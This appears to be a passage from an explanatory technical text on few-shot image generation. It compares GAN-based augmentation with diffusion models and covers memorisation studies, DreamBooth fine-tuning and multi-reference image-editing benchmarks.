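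Later methods produced smaller gains, in experiments that started with more real images. LoFGAN's images raised accuracy from 60.0 to 65.1 per cent on flowers and from 35.1 to 36.2 per cent on animals. AGE's images raised accuracy on animals from 67.3 to 71.4 per cent when the edits were moderate. With edits twice as strong, accuracy fell to 66.1 per cent, slightly lower than with no generated images.

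HypDAE shows that measured variety can increase because the generated images are leaving their class. It varies an image by moving its code towards that of a random image from another class, and a setting called the radius controls how much of the class identity can change. At the radius Li and colleagues chose, 5.5, CLIP rated the results as more similar to the given image (75.2) than to the other one (72.4). At 5.0 the order had reversed (72.2 against 72.9), and at 3.0 the gap was wide (67.9 against 77.0). As the radius fell from 5.5 to 3.0, the variety score rose from 0.74 to 0.90, which would look like an improvement if it were the only measure.

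Participants in Li and colleagues' user study preferred HypDAE to WaveGAN and two editing methods on quality, variety and faithfulness to the given object. The four methods' scores on each question add up to about 10, which suggests that people ranked them from 1 to 4. The study therefore shows which method people preferred, but not how often they thought an image belonged to the class.

In most kinds of flower the number of petals varies, so AGE learns that it can change it. In the few kinds where the number is fixed, this edit mistakenly produces a realistic flower of a different species. *Stable Attribute Group Editing for Reliable Few-shot Image Generation* (2023) reduces such errors by adapting the edits to each class, but a single photograph doesn't show whether the number is fixed. A person who saw only one unfamiliar flower couldn't tell either, unless they already knew something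 about its relatives.

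## Diffusion models given the same few images

A small set of images doesn't cover the variety of a class, and a GAN's discriminator memorises the images it is trained on. A diffusion model has no discriminator, so training one on the same small sets shows which problems remain without adversarial training. Diffusion models came closer to people than GANs did at drawing something from a single example, but only after training on hundreds of related classes.

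### Learning by removing noise

The training program takes an image x, adds random noise of strength σ to every pixel, and gives the noisy result y to a network f. The network has to return the clean image, and its loss is the squared error ‖f(y) − x‖². The program repeats this for many images and noise strengths, from barely visible to strong enough to hide the picture. To make a new image, a sampling program starts from pure noise, moves it a small way towards the network's estimate of the clean image, and repeats this as the noise shrinks.

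Kadkhodaie, Simoncelli and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations*, give the equation behind this procedure. If f is the best possible denoiser, then

$$\frac{f(y)-y}{\sigma^2}=\nabla\log p_\sigma(y)$$

where p_σ is the density of noisy real images. The right-hand side is the direction in which such images become more common. A GAN's generator gets a similar direction from the slope of the discriminator's score, which becomes useless when the discriminator overfits. A diffusion model learns the direction from examples with known answers, and those answers don't change as training goes on.

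The method still has a problem with small datasets. If there are only n training images x₁ to xₙ, the denoiser with the lowest possible loss returns a weighted average of them:

$$f(y)=\frac{\sum_i w_i x_i}{\sum_i w_i},\qquad w_i=e^{-\|y-x_i\|^2/2\sigma^2}$$

The three training images in the earlier example have brightness 1.3, 2.1 and 2.8. For a noisy image with brightness 1.6, the formula gives 1.92 when σ is 1, which is a blend of all three, and 1.30 when σ is 0.1, which matches the nearest training image. As the noise shrinks, every generated image therefore becomes a copy of a training image. A diffusion model makes new images only because its network does not reach the lowest possible loss.

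### Two networks trained on different faces

Kadkhodaie and colleagues tested when this happens by training pairs of networks on downsized photographs from CelebA. The two networks in each pair shared no training images. The researchers then had both generate an image from the same random noise.

| Faces in each set | What the two networks generated |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | near-copies of their own training images |
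| 1,000 | pictures resembling a training image, with some distorted regions |
| 100,000 | almost the same new face from both networks |

Two networks that generate the same face after training on different photographs must have learned something general about faces. This is stronger evidence of generalization than a good score on held-out images, but both networks could still be wrong, because two networks of the same design can make the same mistake.

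Kadkhodaie and colleagues attribute the agreement to the networks' design. Their denoisers break an image into wave-like patterns that follow its outlines and smooth areas, then keep the strong patterns and suppress the weak ones. This method suits photographs, but on artificial images for which a different method was best, the networks still used some of these patterns and did worse than they could have. Their preference for these patterns works like background knowledge that isn't included in a count of training images.

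The figure of 100,000 faces is at the bottom of the range that Karras and colleagues estimated for a high-quality GAN. The 100,000 figure concerns small images and independence from the training set, while the GAN estimate concerns large, sharp images. But neither is evidence that removing the discriminator makes a few thousand images enough.

### How long a model can train before it copies

Copying also depends on how long the model trains. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, trained diffusion models on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. They counted a generated image as a copy if its nearest training image was less than a third as far away as the second nearest.

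The models began to make good images after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the dataset. They began copying training images after roughly 300 steps for each image in the dataset, which is about 300,000 steps for 1,024 faces and nearly 10 million for 32,768. By this rule, a model trained on fewer than about 330 faces starts copying before its images are good. Above that number, there is a period in which the model makes good new images, and that period grows with the dataset.

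Larger training sets delayed copying in proportion to their size even when Bonnaire and colleagues used every training image in every step, so that all models had processed each image equally often. Showing each image less often therefore does not explain the delay.

They found the likely cause in a simplified network whose training they could solve exactly. Its first layer is random and fixed, so training adjusts only the second layer's weights. Each independent combination of those weights settles at its own speed, and the speeds fall into two groups. The fast combinations learn what the images have in common, at a speed that does not depend on how many there are. The slow ones learn the details of individual images, and take longer in proportion to their number. Real networks behave similarly because they fit smooth functions first, and a denoiser that copies training images has to change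 abruptly between one image and the next.

In *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, Marion and Wu (2026) confirmed the proportional delay on 2,048 to 16,384 CIFAR-10 photographs. They consider it mostly settled that large diffusion models rarely copy because copying would take longer than anyone trains. They are still unsure what a model learns before that point.

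In Marion and Wu's experiments, stopping training early did not make up for having few photographs. The best images from 2,048 photographs, before copying began, were varied but of limited quality, and those from 16,384 were better. Larger networks produced better images but began to copy sooner. FID did not help detect copies, because it was almost the same whether they compared the generated images with the training photographs or with new ones.

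Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DomainStudio*, found much the same at 256 pixels, a common size in GAN experiments. They trained diffusion models from random weights on 10, 100 and 1,000 pictures of babies, churches and people in sunglasses. Models trained on 10 or 100 pictures mostly reproduced them, sometimes mirrored. Those trained on 1,000 produced varied images that lacked fine detail. For the baby pictures, the average distance from a generated image to the closest training image or its mirror image, where 0 is an exact copy, was 0.12 with 10 pictures, 0.16 with 100 and 0.46 with 1,000.

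The adversarial game therefore seems to explain why GANs collapse on small sets, but not all of their need for data. A GAN trained too long on 1,000 faces can produce nonsensical images, while a diffusion model trained too long makes recognisable copies of its training images. Neither produces sharp, varied new faces from 100 pictures without help. Diffusion models may copy more readily than GANs, as they did on CIFAR-10. These experiments used different images, networks and measures, so they can't show how many fewer images a diffusion model needs than a GAN.

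### Fine-tuning on ten images

Zhu and colleagues also took diffusion models trained on large collections and fine-tuned them on ten target images. The models adapted within 3,000 to 4,000 steps. The generated images were not exact copies, but they lacked detail and shared hairstyles and expressions. Two images of babies, each generated from its own fixed noise, became more and more alike as fine-tuning continued.

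Fine-tuned GANs lose variety in the same way, which Ojha and colleagues blamed on the discriminator. Diffusion models have no discriminator but still lose variety, so at least part of the problem comes from changing a trained network's weights to fit ten pictures. For diffusion models, Zhu and colleagues adapted the correspondence loss that Ojha and colleagues had designed for GANs and added a similar loss for fine detail. They report better quality and variety than the best GAN methods of the time.

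### DreamBooth: one subject from three to five photographs

A text-to-image model has already learned what dogs look like, so it only needs a few pictures to learn one particular dog. Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2022), in *DreamBooth*, showed how to teach it this without making every dog look the same:

1. The user supplies three to five photographs of the subject.
2. The program picks a rare word, written here as [V], that means almost nothing to the model. Ordinary words such as "special" worked worse because the model first had to unlearn their meaning.
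3. It labels every photograph "a [V] dog". The word "dog" links the new subject to what the model knows about dogs in general.
4. Before fine-tuning, the original model generates about 1,000 images for the prompt "a dog".
5. The program fine-tunes the whole model for about 1,000 steps on both sets of images, which takes around five minutes on one graphics card.

Leaving out factors that depend on the noise level, the loss is

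$$\|f(y,\text{“a [V] dog”})-x\|^2+\lambda\,\|f(y',\text{“a dog”})-x'\|^2$$

Here x is a photograph of the subject, x′ is an image of a dog generated by the model, y and y′ are their noisy versions, and λ is usually 1. The second term penalises the model if the prompt "a dog" stops producing the variety of dogs it produced before.

Ruiz and colleagues tested 15 subjects with and without this term. Without it, images of random members of the class resembled the subject more closely (0.664 against 0.493 on a similarity scale). Adding the term made images of the subject slightly more varied but slightly less faithful. The class word mattered much more. Similarity to the real subject was 0.744 with the correct word, 0.454 with a wrong one and 0.303 with none. Using the wrong word "can" for a backpack, for example, sometimes produced cylindrical backpacks.

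From four photographs of a cat's front, the model also drew the cat from behind. None of the four showed its back, so the model must have filled this in from other cats. Stable Diffusion, one of the two models Ruiz and colleagues used, trained on 400 million captioned images by the count given earlier. With four new photographs, that is 100 million background images for each new one. (The 1,000 generated dogs don't add to the count, because they contain only what the model already knew.)

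DreamBooth learns to depict one individual subject, which is easier than learning a class. Zhu and colleagues tested whether it could generate different houses of the same kind, using ten of Van Gogh's paintings of houses and, separately, ten pictures of haunted houses. Even with the prior-preservation loss, it overfitted and repeated houses from the training pictures. Ruiz and colleagues also observed overfitting, mainly when the prompt described a setting similar to the one in the photographs.

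### Twenty photographs of a cat breed

In *When Generative Augmentation Hurts* (March 2026), Gupta and Brown compared a GAN and a diffusion model at making extra training images for classes with too few photographs. They used 7,349 pictures of 37 cat and dog breeds. For training, they cut three cat breeds to 20 photographs and five others to 50, and left the remaining 29 breeds with about 155 each.

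For each of the eight scarce breeds, Gupta and Brown trained FastGAN, the small GAN designed for about 100 images, from random weights. They also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 with LoRA, which freezes a network and trains small added matrices. Each generator made 500 images per breed. They then trained a classifier, pre-trained on ImageNet, on the real and generated images together and tested it on real photographs only. The table gives averages over three runs.

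| Images added to each scarce breed | Accuracy, scarce breeds | Accuracy, other breeds | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 93.8% | 12.8 |
| 500 altered copies of real photographs | 79.1% | 93.9% | 14.8 |
| 500 from FastGAN | 77.8% | 93.3% | 15.4 |
| 500 from Stable Diffusion | 82.7% | 93.8% | 11.1 |
| 250 from each generator | 80.7% | 93.7% | 12.9 |

FastGAN's images made the classifier worse, and the effect was statistically significant despite the small number of runs. In one run, accuracy on the Birman, a breed with 20 photographs, fell from 47.5 to 30.0 per cent (about 19 correct answers in 40 to 12). For the breeds with 20 photographs, FastGAN's images formed a few tight clusters away from the real ones, which Gupta and Brown interpret as mode collapse. The improvement from Stable Diffusion was not significant (p = 0.35 for the gap) and may be due to chance.

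Some of the harm may not come from GANs, since altering the real photographs widened the gap almost as much on average, though less consistently. Adding 500 images to a breed with 20 makes 96 per cent of its training set artificial, and Gupta and Brown did not try adding fewer. They may also have tested a weaker version of FastGAN, since their description of its training does not mention the redrawing task that gave the original most of its advantage over a plain GAN.

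The bigger difficulty is that the two generators did not have the same data. FastGAN had only 20 or 50 photographs. Stable Diffusion had the same photographs plus the captioned images from its pre-training, which almost certainly included the breeds, and the prompts named the breed. Gupta and Brown did not test Stable Diffusion without fine-tuning, so the results don't show how much it learned from the 20 photographs. The comparison is good evidence for using a pre-trained model when images are scarce, but it provides little evidence on whether diffusion models need less data than GANs. Testing that would require training a diffusion model from random weights on the same 20 photographs, and the experiments on small sets suggest that it would copy them.

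### Reference pictures without retraining

Image models of 2026 can take a new picture as input along with the prompt, without changing any weights. In *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), Willison, a software developer, gave OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 a line chart and asked it to add a raccoon scientist studying the chart. The resulting image contains the chart with a raccoon in a lab coat in front of it. A later version, released in November, keeps characters and products consistent as the user edits, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026).

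*MDMR-Bench* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven such models on 2,390 tasks, most with two to four reference pictures. A typical task combines people or objects from different pictures, or transfers a hairstyle or painting style from one picture to another. Another AI model, Gemini-3-Pro, answered yes-or-no questions about each result, and each tested model's score is the percentage of favourable answers. The table lists the two best closed models and the two best open ones.

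| Model | Keeps details of the references | Follows the instruction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 87.4 | 90.1 | 88.8 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 84.6 | 91.2 | 85.1 |
| FLUX.2 (open) | 50.0 | 46.5 | 51.3 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit (open) | 46.4 | 47.7 | 49.9 |

Scores fell as the number of reference pictures rose. About half of the tasks include at least one picture made by Nano Banana Pro or GPT-Image-1.5. This might favour models from the same companies, but their lead over the open models is probably too large for this to explain.

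Part of that gap may come from how people use the open models. *AutoRef* (2026) describes software that directs a small version of FLUX.2 through tasks with four reference pictures. With this software, the small model performed about as well as closed models such as GPT-Image-1.5 and Nano Banana Pro. In one example, Nano Banana Pro combined the references so crudely that the result looked cut and pasted.

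These tests score a model on how well it reproduces what is in the reference pictures, as DreamBooth does with a single dog. With Omniglot, people saw an unfamiliar character and produced a new example of it. None of the task types in MDMR-Bench requires a model to do this with an unfamiliar kind of thing.
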